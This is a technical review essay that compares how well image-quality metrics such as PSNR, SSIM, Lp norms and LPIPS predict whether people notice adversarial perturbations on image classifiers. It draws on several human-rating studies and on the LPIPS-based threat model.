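MAD (most apparent distortion) came first on all four measures. It combines two calculations. For faint distortions, it estimates whether a viewer could detect them against the background, and for obvious ones, it compares the overall appearance of the two images. That design suits a set of images whose distortions range from invisible to severe. UQI (universal quality index), the predecessor of SSIM, has the lowest rank correlation of the fifteen metrics.

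The researchers concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible a perturbation is, and that full-reference metrics are a solid alternative. Their results support the conclusion about Lp norms for L-infinity but not for L2. L2 ranks images of the same size exactly as PSNR does, and PSNR is one of the metrics they recommend. Only MAD has a higher rank correlation with the human ratings than L2 and PSNR. SSIM and the other metrics that use properties of human vision all have lower correlations, although VSI (0.955) and GSIM (0.954) are very close.

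Fezza and colleagues call L2 "acceptable" but place it below the full-reference metrics, probably because of the linear correlations. Even on that measure, L2 beats seven of the fifteen. The curve fitting that separates L2 from PSNR probably also explains why GSIM's linear correlation is only 0.835 when its rank correlation is 0.954.

SSIM does worse than PSNR here, much as it does for noise in the older rating sets, but the difference is weak evidence that PSNR matches human ratings better. If the 360 images were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.95 to 0.97 for PSNR and 0.93 to 0.95 for SSIM. But the images come from only 12 photographs, so the real intervals are probably wider. Twelve photographs are also too few to test SSIM's main advantage, which is that it allows for texture that hides noise, especially when attack strength varies this much.

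L-infinity clearly predicts the ratings poorly. Its typical error is 1.12 points, while the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.31, inferred from the errors in the table. Predicting the average rating for every image would therefore have been only slightly less accurate than using L-infinity.

L-infinity probably fails because the comparison mixes different kinds of attack. A Carlini–Wagner image can contain a few large pixel changes and still have a much smaller L2 than an FGSM image in which every value changes slightly. If observers' ratings follow L2, a handful of such pairs greatly lowers L-infinity's rank correlation.

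This problem can't arise within FGSM alone. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so L-infinity and PSNR should rank the images in almost the same order. The 0.645 is a reason not to use L-infinity to compare the visibility of different attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger budget makes a given attack more visible.

Fezza and colleagues did not publish separate correlations for each attack, but anyone can calculate them from the images and the spreadsheet of ratings on the project's page, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification (dataset)*. Liu and colleagues overlooked this dataset when they later wrote that no public dataset of adversarial perturbations existed.

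L0 has a rank correlation of 0.915, higher than UQI and IFC, two of the fifteen full-reference metrics. This is the strangest result, because L0 only counts changed pixels and FGSM changes nearly every pixel at every strength, so L0 should be close to useless for telling weak FGSM images from strong ones. Rounding may partly explain it, because very small changes disappear when an image file stores whole grey levels, which leaves more pixels unchanged in the weakest attacks. Still, the test is probably easy if a simple pixel count does this well.

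### Why a wide range of strengths raises the correlation

Most of the ease comes from the spread of strengths. Almost any metric can tell an invisible perturbation from a severe one, and a set that contains plenty of both rewards it for doing so. Ten invented images show how much this can hide:

| Image | PSNR (dB) | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 4.7 |
| B | 51 | 4.8 |
| C | 48 | 4.9 |
| D | 44 | 4.6 |
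| E | 38 | 4.0 |
| F | 33 | 3.4 |
| G | 28 | 2.7 |
| H | 23 | 2.1 |
| I | 18 | 1.5 |
| J | 12 | 1.1 |

PSNR and the observers disagree only about A and C, which swap places. Each of the two is off by two ranks, so the squared differences add up to 8. Over all ten images,

$$\text{SROCC} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{10 \times 99} = 0.95$$

Among the four barely visible images, A to D, the same swap gives

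$$\text{SROCC} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{4 \times 15} = 0.20$$

The linear correlation also falls, from 0.98 to 0.27. Chance alone could produce a swap like this. With 18 observers, a MOS shifts by 0.11 if two of them change their grade by one step, which is enough to reorder neighbours among the top four but not images E to J, whose ratings are at least 0.4 apart.

Even with 360 images, a metric can correlate highly with human ratings over the full range and still fail to rank images with similarly visible perturbations. Suppose a metric correctly sorts the images into five equal groups, from least to most visible perturbation, but orders the 72 images within each group at random. The spread of ranks within a group accounts for only $1/5^2$ of the total variance in ranks, so the expected rank correlation with human ratings is $1 - 1/25 = 0.96$. PSNR reached 0.958. PSNR surely orders images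 within a group better than this imaginary metric does, but a correlation over the full range can't show that. The imaginary metric would also be useless for comparing two attacks from the least visible group, which is the comparison that matters in attack papers.

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, and $r$ is the linear correlation in the whole set, then the correlation in a narrower part is

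$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the metric's scores in that part divided by their standard deviation in the whole set. In *Beyond Correlation*, Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into three equal groups, and the correlations within the groups differed substantially from 0.80. For normally distributed data like theirs, the formula gives about 0.58 in the two outer groups and 0.31 in the middle one. They also found large deviations in real data when they split 180 compressed photographs by human rating and recalculated SSIM's correlations.

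The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much PSNR's linear correlation on the adversarial images drops when its predictions cover a narrower range. PSNR's fitted predictions have a standard deviation of about $0.962 \times 1.31 = 1.26$ points. Predictions spread evenly between 4 and 5 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, which is 0.23 times as large ($u = 0.23$), and the correlation would drop from 0.962 to about 0.63. For predictions between 4.5 and 5, it would drop to about 0.37.

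This estimate assumes that PSNR's errors are as large near the top of the scale as elsewhere. They are probably smaller there, since observers have little room to disagree about an image that looks almost perfect. If they were 30% smaller, the correlations would be about 0.76 and 0.50.

Measurements on compressed photographs support smaller errors. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, tested metrics on 300 images with ratings in just-noticeable-difference (JND) units, where a typical observer has a 50% chance of noticing a difference of one unit. The ratings ran from 0 to 3.8. For images at or below one unit, the typical errors of PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS were 20 to 35% smaller than over the full set. The rank correlations were as follows:

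| Metric | All 300 images | Up to 1 JND (115 images) | Above 1 JND (185 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.704 |
| LPIPS | 0.867 | 0.814 | 0.612 |
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.400 |

All three metrics correlate less with human ratings within each half of the images than across the full set, as expected from the range effect. The drop is small among the subtle images but large among the visibly damaged ones, so faint distortions are not always the hardest to rank. The ten-image example therefore doesn't show how far a correlation will fall.

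The good results on subtle images may be partly due to how Mohammadi and colleagues obtained the ratings. In part of the experiment, observers saw the pictures at twice the size and with the differences doubled, flickering between the clean and the compressed version. This let them rank distortions they would miss in ordinary viewing. The observers of the adversarial images had no such help and had only one grade, 5, for all distortions they couldn't see. A MOS of 4.94 instead of 5.00 means one person out of 18 gave a 4. Much of the ranking among images with the least visible perturbations may be noise of this kind, which no metric could predict.

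Liu and colleagues also object mainly to the grading scale. They argue that it makes fine distinctions between degrees of annoyance but treats all hardly perceptible perturbations as identical, so metrics developed from such ratings can't compare stealthy attacks fairly. This is a limitation for an attack designer who wants to know which of two invisible perturbations has more margin before people notice it, but a single grade for "imperceptible" is reasonable for testing whether people notice a perturbation at all. There is no published count for the 360 images of how many observers chose grade 5 at each PSNR or SSIM value, though it could be worked out from the spreadsheet.

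### The STAAQ database

*Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images* (Mezher, Deng and Karam, 2022) presents a second set of ratings. The researchers saw no clear consensus on whether the usual metrics worked for attacked images or which metric was best. They asked people to rate images altered by well-known and recent attacks against the originals. They named the resulting database Subjective Testing Adversarial Attack Quality (STAAQ) and used it to test how well popular metrics predict the ratings.

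According to Liu and colleagues, STAAQ and the 360-image set were the only earlier studies of how visible restricted attacks are, and both used the five-grade scale and covered at most two types of attack. They group attacks by mechanism, so FGSM and its multi-step variants count as one type and Carlini–Wagner as another. Their own set of 10,586 images added attacks that change a few scattered pixels, repaint square blocks or generate the perturbation with a separate network. *SCOOTER* later collected human judgments of unrestricted attacks.

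## The point at which people first notice a perturbation

A five-grade scale mostly measures how much a visible change bothers people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked how strong a perturbation has to be before people see it. Of the 32 attack papers they surveyed, 27 measured perturbations with an Lp norm. Half of the 27 used it because earlier papers had, and another fifth assumed without evidence that it matched human perception.

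### The earlier labelling test

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tested the norms on people indirectly. They asked 399 online participants to label thumbnails of either handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or objects such as cats and trucks (32 by 32). One group saw clean images, another saw ordinary attacked versions, and a third saw versions with perturbations of a similar norm, designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, its versions can't look alike.

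These are the shares of correct labels, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Size of the change | Clean | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: about 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (objects) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (objects) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For the objects, similar attack programs produced both sets of images, steering one towards high SSIM and the other towards low SSIM.

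The L2 row is good evidence that SSIM tracks human recognition better than PSNR does. Both sets have an L2 of 6, which on these thumbnails is a PSNR of 19.3 dB, but people recognised 89% of one set and 57% of the other. SSIM was higher for the set that people recognised more easily. Sharif and colleagues instead stress SSIM's failures. They swapped the faces of two actors and got an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while adding uniform noise to the original gave only 0.87.

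Sen and colleagues object that this study covered only three norms and had to choose a limit for each in advance. Their most serious objection is to the labelling task, because people notice small changes in a normal-sized photograph well before they change their minds about what it shows. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is only a proxy for similarity. Disagreement about the label proves that two images look different, but people can also see a difference and agree on the label, since they could easily notice stray specks on a 7 and still call it a 7.

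### Strengthening the change one step at a time

Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel. They prepared ten perturbation directions for each photograph. A direction sets how much each colour value changes relative to the others, and a strength, $a$, multiplies the whole pattern.

Eight of the ten directions were artificial. They raised each selected value by $a$ grey levels if it started below 128 and lowered it by $a$ otherwise. Two of them changed a single red value. Four changed 288 values each: scattered red values, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, red values around the animal's eyes, and a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels. One changed a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, and one changed the whole picture. The other two directions came from FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception v3.

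Experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part on their own computers or tablets. Each trial began with the original photograph. The right arrow key strengthened the perturbation by one step, and the left arrow key weakened it. Participants submitted the image when it looked just noticeably different from the original. On the artificial directions, they could give up if they saw no difference even at strength 128.

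Four extra trials served as an attention check. In these, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and anyone who submitted outside steps 18 to 22 on any of them failed. Of the 68 recruits, 42 passed, and the analysis uses only their answers.

### The equal-score test

If a metric $d$ matches perception, all the just-noticeable versions of one original should get the same score. For an original $x_0$ and two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ that become noticeable at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$,

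$$d(x_0 + a_1v_1,\; x_0) = d(x_0 + a_2v_2,\; x_0)$$

Researchers don't need to know this score in advance, so they don't have to choose a limit. The score may also differ between photographs, so a metric could pass the test without having one cut-off that works for all of them.

The artificial directions make the test especially simple for Lp norms. If a perturbation changes $s$ values by $a$ levels each, its norm is

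$$\|av\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

No Lp norm can account for the results on the cat image. Under any Lp norm, two directions with the same $s$ should become noticeable at the same strength, but people noticed the 288 scattered red values at a median strength of 62 and the 288 red values around the eyes at only 37. If the two sets of answers came from the same distribution, a gap this large would arise about once in 100,000 experiments.

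Sen and colleagues expected this result because people pay attention to eyes. But the altered values around the eyes are also closer together than the scattered ones, so the comparison can't show whether attention or spacing explains the result.

Colour also affects when people notice a perturbation. On the panda image, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median strength of 57.5. They noticed changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which also alter 288 values, at a median strength of 31.

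On the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at a median strength of 6, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. This was the oddest result, because the whole-picture change includes everything in the square change and more. At the same strength, L-infinity gives the two changes equal scores, and every other Lp norm gives the whole-picture change a higher one. Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black-and-white fur made the edges of the square stand out.

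They did not report PSNR, but it follows from the median strengths. For the panda, the just-noticeable images have these values:

| Change | Median strength (grey levels) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 | 48.0 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 42.6 |
| Central square | 6 | 42.0 |
| FGSM | about 4 | 36.1 |
| Whole picture | 9.5 | 28.6 |

According to the participants, the changes in these images are equally noticeable, but the images' PSNRs differ by up to 19 dB. In the macaw image, the PGD perturbation became noticeable at about 42.0 dB and the whole-picture change at 29.5 dB.

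PSNR ranked the 360 laboratory images from gradient attacks far better than you would expect from this spread. Those attacks mostly add fine noise, and their strengths varied greatly, whereas Sen and colleagues chose changes of very different shapes. Comparing FGSM with PGD on the same photograph would be more informative about real attacks, and anyone can do this with the released data.

L-infinity also fails to predict when people notice a perturbation. On the cat, people noticed the small rectangle at a median strength of 35 and the large square at 12. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the study, shows that the common budget of 8 grey levels is too low for some perturbations and too high for others. Inception v3 labels the cat a lynx once the rectangle reaches strength 20,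 so strengths from 20 to 34 fool the classifier before a typical participant notices anything. A defence that covers only changes of up to 8 levels doesn't protect against these attacks. On the panda, the same budget allows FGSM perturbations twice as strong as those people noticed.

### SSIM and deep features

Sen and colleagues compared the SSIM scores of just-noticeable panda images under the whole-picture change and under FGSM. The distributions of 1 − SSIM differed so much that chance would produce such a gap about once in a billion experiments. The study used a 7 by 7 pixel window without Gaussian weights, so the standard 11 by 11 window would give somewhat different scores, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

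*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) helps explain SSIM's failure. The researchers tested 34 metrics on simple striped patterns and compared the scores with established measurements of when people can see such patterns. A metric gets a high alignment score if its output rises consistently with the pattern's contrast, measured in multiples of the human detection threshold.

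| Metric | Pattern on a plain background | Pattern hidden in noise |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.569 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.393 | 0.839 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.291 | 0.903 |

SSIM responds most strongly to very fine patterns, while human eyes are most sensitive to medium ones. Hammou and colleagues also found that SSIM hardly accounts for masking in these tests, although its formula divides squared error by local variance. Its window may be too small to capture the variation in a coarse background pattern. LPIPS accounts for masking far better, but on a plain background it does slightly worse than PSNR.

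Sen and colleagues' deep-feature measure is the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, which represents each image as 2,048 numbers. Unlike LPIPS, which they did not test, this measure uses a single layer and no weights learned from human judgments.

For the macaw, the median distance in Inception v3's last hidden layer was 1.8 for just-noticeable images with scattered red values and 13.6 for those with PGD perturbations. A large gap was almost inevitable because PGD had attacked this same network. The network computes its label from that layer, so an attack that changes the label must also change the layer. The result is a good reason not to measure visibility with the final features of the attacked network, but only weak evidence against deep features in general.

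The last layer is also an unfavourable choice. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) computed the image changes to which each of several layers of the VGG16 network was most and least sensitive. Ten observers saw a clean and a distorted image in turn and said which looked more distorted. The researchers adjusted the strength of the distortion to estimate the threshold at which observers were right 75% of the time. A good model of vision should produce a large gap between the thresholds for its two changes, and the early layers of VGG16 produced a larger gap than the later ones.

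Berardino and colleagues also tested a measure closer to LPIPS, a weighted sum of errors over all of VGG16's convolutional layers. Its linear correlation with human ratings of ordinary distortions was 0.84, but it predicted detection thresholds somewhat worse than the early layers alone. A 12-parameter model of early vision had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings and predicted the thresholds much better. A metric that agrees well with quality ratings may therefore still be poor at predicting what people will notice.

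### Why the 3-norm came closest

No measure passed the equal-score test, so Sen and colleagues also asked which came closest. They divided each just-noticeable image's score by the score between the original and a black image, then calculated the standard deviation across all participants and directions. A perfect metric would have a standard deviation of 0. The 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the absolute pixel changes and takes the cube root, had the lowest standard deviation.

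The two blocks on the cat show why an exponent near 3 works well:

| Norm | 8 by 12 rectangle at strength 35 | 101 by 101 square at strength 12 | Larger score ÷ smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| L3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

People notice a fainter change when it covers a larger area, but L1 and L2 give too much weight to area, and L-infinity gives it none. The 3-norm gives area some weight, but less than L2 does.

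Vision research has found similar exponents. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008) reports that experiments on detecting striped patterns typically find that visibility adds up with an exponent of about 3.5. In the paper's own experiments, people rated differences between photographs that varied in one respect, such as colour or blur, or in two at once. An exponent of 2.84 best predicted the rating of a double change from the ratings of the two single changes. That exponent combines perceived differences, not pixel errors, so its match with the 3-norm is suggestive at most.

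The 2020 version measures fit differently. It finds the median score for each direction and divides the largest median by the smallest, so a perfect metric would get 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Deep features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

L-infinity does better than L3 on the panda, so L3 does not lead on every image. The ratios for L2 and L3 also depend heavily on the directions that change a single red value. About half of the participants gave up on those directions, and this table excludes their answers. Sen and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the strength at which the first quarter of participants noticed each change. L3 again did best on the macaw and the cat, and L-infinity did best on the panda.

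SSIM's very large ratios are misleading because they depend on the units of the score. On the panda image, L2 has a ratio of 143, while mean squared error would have about 20,000 and PSNR about 2.5, although all three contain the same information. For noise-like changes, 1 − SSIM grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's strength, so its square root is fairer to compare with L2. Taking the square root gives ratios of 167, 239 and 109, which are worse than L2's but not hundreds of times worse.

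The 2019 method has the opposite bias. Its normalised scores are small fractions, and squaring them brings them closer together, so squared error would appear to fit better than L2. The equal-score tests avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores, so their rejection of L2 applies equally to PSNR.

### What the just-noticeable images can't settle

There are only three photographs, and each formal test uses just one of them. A single clear counterexample can refute the claim that a metric always matches perception, but three photographs are too few to estimate how often or how badly a metric fails on photographs in general.

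The thresholds also depend on what each participant counted as "noticeable". Every trial contained a real change, so there is no way to measure the false-alarm rate, and some of those who reported seeing a single red value change may have imagined it. The forced-choice method of Berardino and colleagues largely avoids this problem. All participants did the trials in the same order, so practice could have lowered the thresholds for later directions.

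Participants in Sen and colleagues' study could look back at the original at any time, which someone inspecting images in practice may be unable to do. People can still notice common perturbations without that help. In the bird-photograph survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people judged one image at a time and identified most of the perturbed images at a budget of 4/255, and over 80% at 8/255. However, they had seen an example of an 8/255 perturbation beforehand, and the survey also included the clean version of each picture.

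Perturbations with the same budget can be much harder to see on other pictures. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations on high-resolution photographs of faces. At 8/255, volunteers correctly picked the perturbed image from each pair 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

No one uses eight of Sen and colleagues' ten directions as attacks, and these eight differ from one another far more than FGSM differs from PGD. They help show what a metric fails to measure, but they probably exaggerate its errors in comparing two ordinary attacks. A metric that fails the equal-score test can still be useful. PSNR, for example, falls with each step along any one direction, so it correctly ranks different strengths of the same perturbation on the same photograph.

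## LPIPS against crowd detection across several kinds of attack

The main human evidence for LPIPS on adversarial images comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, a 2020 preprint by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi that appeared at a conference in 2021. They wanted a single limit on perturbations that would cover many kinds of attack, and tested whether LPIPS could provide it.

### The task and the seven attacks

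In the published study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used for ordinary distortions, with the same timing of one second per image and a quarter-second gap. One image was a clean photograph from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and the other was an attacked version of it. The perceptibility of an attack is the share of its pairs that workers called different. The false-alarm rate was low, with workers calling only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

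Most of the distortions Zhang and colleagues tested were easy to see. Their participants called about 72% of the distorted patches different, while many of the attacks here went unnoticed most of the time.

Two of the seven attacks limit the L-infinity or L2 norm of the perturbation. The JPEG attack alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores. StAdv bends the image by moving pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv changes colours by applying one function to the whole picture. The other two attacks, PPGD (perceptual projected gradient descent) and LPA (Lagrangian perceptual attack), were new and limit the LPIPS distance.

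Each attack ran at three strengths, which makes 21 settings. The paper gives about 1,000 judgments per setting but a total of only 14,000, on 2,800 pairs. The slides for the *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* talk give a total of 21,000, which matches 1,000 for each of the 21 settings, so the paper's total is probably a mistake. These figures count judgments, and one worker can contribute many.

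Laidlaw and colleagues computed each attack's perturbations against a classifier trained to resist that attack, while Fezza and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier. Perturbations of the same size may therefore look different in the two studies.

The first version of the preprint describes another experiment, with 14 attacks and 37,000 judgments. Workers saw the clean and the attacked image for two seconds and picked the original, so guessing gives 50%. These are its results for the seven attacks that remained in the published study, with the limit on each attack in brackets:

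| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (grey levels) | 57% (2) | 63% (4) | 82% (8) |
| L2 (grey levels) | 54% (600) | 62% (1,200) | 82% (2,400) |
| JPEG | 55% (0.0625) | 68% (0.125) | 87% (0.25) |
| StAdv | 56% (0.025) | 67% (0.05) | 79% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv | 61% (0.03) | 76% (0.06) | 89% (0.12) |
| PPGD (LPIPS) | 53% (0.25) | 59% (0.5) | 75% (1) |
| LPA (LPIPS) | 63% (0.25) | 71% (0.5) | 77% (1) |

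The medium limits are the same in *perceptual-advex*, the code repository for the published paper.

### A correlation of 0.94, against 0.88 for L2

Laidlaw and colleagues modified the standard LPIPS by dropping the weights learned from human judgments and taking the square root of the summed squared differences. An LPIPS of 0.5 in their paper would therefore be 0.25 under the standard formula with every weight set to 1.

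For each setting, they averaged LPIPS over the image pairs and compared the average with the setting's perceptibility. Across the settings, LPIPS with AlexNet features had a linear correlation of 0.94 with perceptibility. ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, did almost as well. The talk slides give 0.88 for L2. The paper shows the other results, including SSIM's, in a bar chart. It also reports that LPIPS beat L2 even when the network was untrained, with random weights.

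L2's 0.88 is surprisingly good for a measure that LPIPS was meant to replace. With only 21 settings, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and 0.72 to 0.95 for L2, even if the settings were independent. The settings are three strengths each of seven attacks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The overlap between the intervals doesn't rule out a real difference, because both metrics scored the same images, but LPIPS's lead over L2 is uncertain.

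AlexNet's correlation was 0.84 in the first version of the preprint. That experiment used a different task and more kinds of attack, including artificial snow and fog, and either difference could explain the lower correlation. The 0.84 is probably relevant to how well LPIPS would work on an unfamiliar attack.

PPGD and LPA are a harder test of LPIPS because both search for the most damaging change that an LPIPS limit allows. They could therefore have produced glaring changes with low LPIPS distances. The high correlation suggests that this did not happen on a large scale.

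### Why network features tolerate shifts and recolouring

The two Lp attacks had similar detection rates at fairly close L2 distances. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 4 grey levels gives an L2 distance of about 1,550. In the first experiment, people picked the original 63% of the time at that L-infinity limit and 62% of the time at an L2 limit of 1,200.

Pixel distance is much less reliable when an attack moves content or changes its colour. For example, an image might have vertical stripes, each two pixels wide, that alternate between grey levels of 100 and 150. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes half of the pixels by 50 levels. The stripes look the same after the shift, but the mean squared error is 1,250 and the PSNR is 17.2 dB, far worse than the 30.1 dB for random noise of 8 levels.

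A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical stripes will respond just as strongly to the shifted stripes, one pixel further along. Pooling layers then keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a shift of one pixel often makes little difference to the later layers. Both properties come from the network's architecture, which may be why LPIPS beat L2 even with untrained networks.

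Something similar happens with colour. Adding 10 levels to every red value lowers PSNR to 32.9 dB. An edge-detecting filter mostly compares the two sides of an edge, so a constant added to both cancels out. ReColorAdv's changes are less uniform, but they usually leave edges and textures in place. LPIPS also divides out the overall strength of the features at each position, which makes it less sensitive to an even loss of contrast. It still registers recolouring to some extent, because some filters respond to colour itself.

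Laidlaw and colleagues also measured the distances directly. L-infinity and L2 distances differed greatly between kinds of attack, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people found about equally visible.

### What averaging over images hides

The 0.94 measures how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of an attack setting averaged over many photographs, not how well it predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph. Averaging removes the differences between photographs, and LPIPS may fail to predict those differences.

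The invented example below has three attack settings with three images each. Each cell gives an image's LPIPS and the share of people who notice the change.

| Setting | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1, 30% | 0.3, 0% | 0.5, 30% | 0.3, 20% |
| Medium | 0.3, 50% | 0.5, 20% | 0.7, 50% | 0.5, 40% |
| Strong | 0.5, 70% | 0.7, 40% | 0.9, 70% | 0.7, 60% |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Across the nine individual images, the correlation is only 0.53, and within any one setting it is 0. Three of the images have an LPIPS of 0.5, and people notice the change in 30%, 20% and 70% of cases, so knowing only that an image has an LPIPS of 0.5 is little help in predicting whether people will notice the change.

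The size of the drop depends on how much the images within each setting vary. Let $R$ be the correlation between the averages and $w$ the correlation within settings. If a share $b_x$ of the variance in LPIPS and a share $b_y$ of the variance in detection rates lies between settings, the correlation over individual images is

$$r = R\sqrt{b_x b_y} + w\sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}$$

With $R = 0.94$ and half of each variance between settings, $r$ is 0.47 if LPIPS can't rank images within a setting at all ($w = 0$), 0.72 if $w = 0.5$, and 0.94 if LPIPS works as well within settings as between them ($w = 0.94$). The published correlation is compatible with any of these values of $r$.

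Laidlaw and colleagues had a good statistical reason to average. Judging from their totals, they collected about five judgments per pair. If the true detection rate is 30%, an estimate from five judgments has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. With 1,000 judgments, the error is about 1.4 points, or somewhat more because the same workers and photographs recur. A correlation over single pairs would therefore be weak even for a perfect metric, unless the calculation allowed for this noise. *perceptual-advex* links to the study data, so anyone can attempt that calculation. *SCOOTER* later analysed human judgments of recoloured images image by image.

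### Limiting an attack by its LPIPS

A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally include every change that fools the classifier and that people can't see. They write $d^*$ for how different two images look to people and $\epsilon^*$ for the distance below which people can't tell them apart. Nobody can compute $d^*$, so they replace it with LPIPS, written $d$. For a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker may use any image $\tilde{x}$ that satisfies

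$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the classifier. They call this the neural perceptual threat model, and they train classifiers on attacks that follow it.

It worked as a defence. On ImageNet-100, the best of these classifiers was right on 32.5% of images, counting an image as wrong if any of the five older attacks succeeded, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained against L2 attacks. However, the best classifier was less accurate on clean images, at 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for L2 training and 89.1% for ordinary training.

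Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the attacks within the LPIPS limit closely approximate the set of invisible attacks. This claim is much stronger than a correlation can support, because it requires one LPIPS value to separate visible from invisible changes in every photograph and for every kind of attack. They acknowledge that $\epsilon^*$ may depend on the photograph, but they use the same $\epsilon$ for all photographs.

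The paper's own two attacks, PPGD and LPA, differ in visibility at the same LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs different. If people who saw no change still answered "different" 4.1% of the time, about 5% noticed the change in PPGD pairs and 24% in LPA pairs. In the first experiment, people spotted LPA at a limit of 0.25 slightly more often than PPGD at 0.5. The limit is only a maximum, so some of the gap may arise because PPGD stays further below it. Even so, a defender who sets the limit at 0.5 can't tell from that number how visible the permitted attacks will be.

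The limit also has to hold against attackers who search for its weaknesses. The study measured only images from seven attacks, but the threat model covers every image within the limit. An attacker would look for images where LPIPS doesn't match human perception, as attacks aimed at LPIPS itself do. If the limit admits visible changes, the defender wastes effort and perhaps some clean accuracy, but if it excludes invisible ones, the classifier remains open to them.

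In one version of the training, the classifier being trained also computes LPIPS, so the metric changes as the classifier learns. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the result for untrained networks as reassurance that the early stages of training are sound. That result shows only that an untrained network is better than L2, and their human study can't validate every network that arises during training.

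The success of the defence is weak evidence that the limit matches human vision, because the perturbations used in training often exceed it. To save time, the training attack skips the final step that brings an image back within the limit. When the researchers restored this step on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, accuracy against four older attacks together fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 without the step cut accuracy to 4.9%. The defence evidently needs strong perturbations in training, whether or not people can see them.

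### Human tests and LPIPS scores since 2021

Recent human tests of restricted attacks mostly relate detection to the perturbation budget, so they don't repeat the LPIPS result. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* includes a bird-photograph survey meant to show what each budget means for human viewers.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested attacks on models that take both images and text. Participants saw 25 clean images and 25 attacked with the paper's own method, M-Attack-V2, and labelled each as clean or perturbed. They identified 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at 8. At the lower budget, they also made more mistakes on clean images.

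In a second test, ten people saw ten images from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. The researchers told them that half of the 40 images were perturbed, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. People picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Because each person had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them. The ranking is still evidence that attacks with equal budgets can differ greatly in visibility. LPIPS might predict such differences better than the budget does, and scoring the same 40 images would be an easy way to test this.

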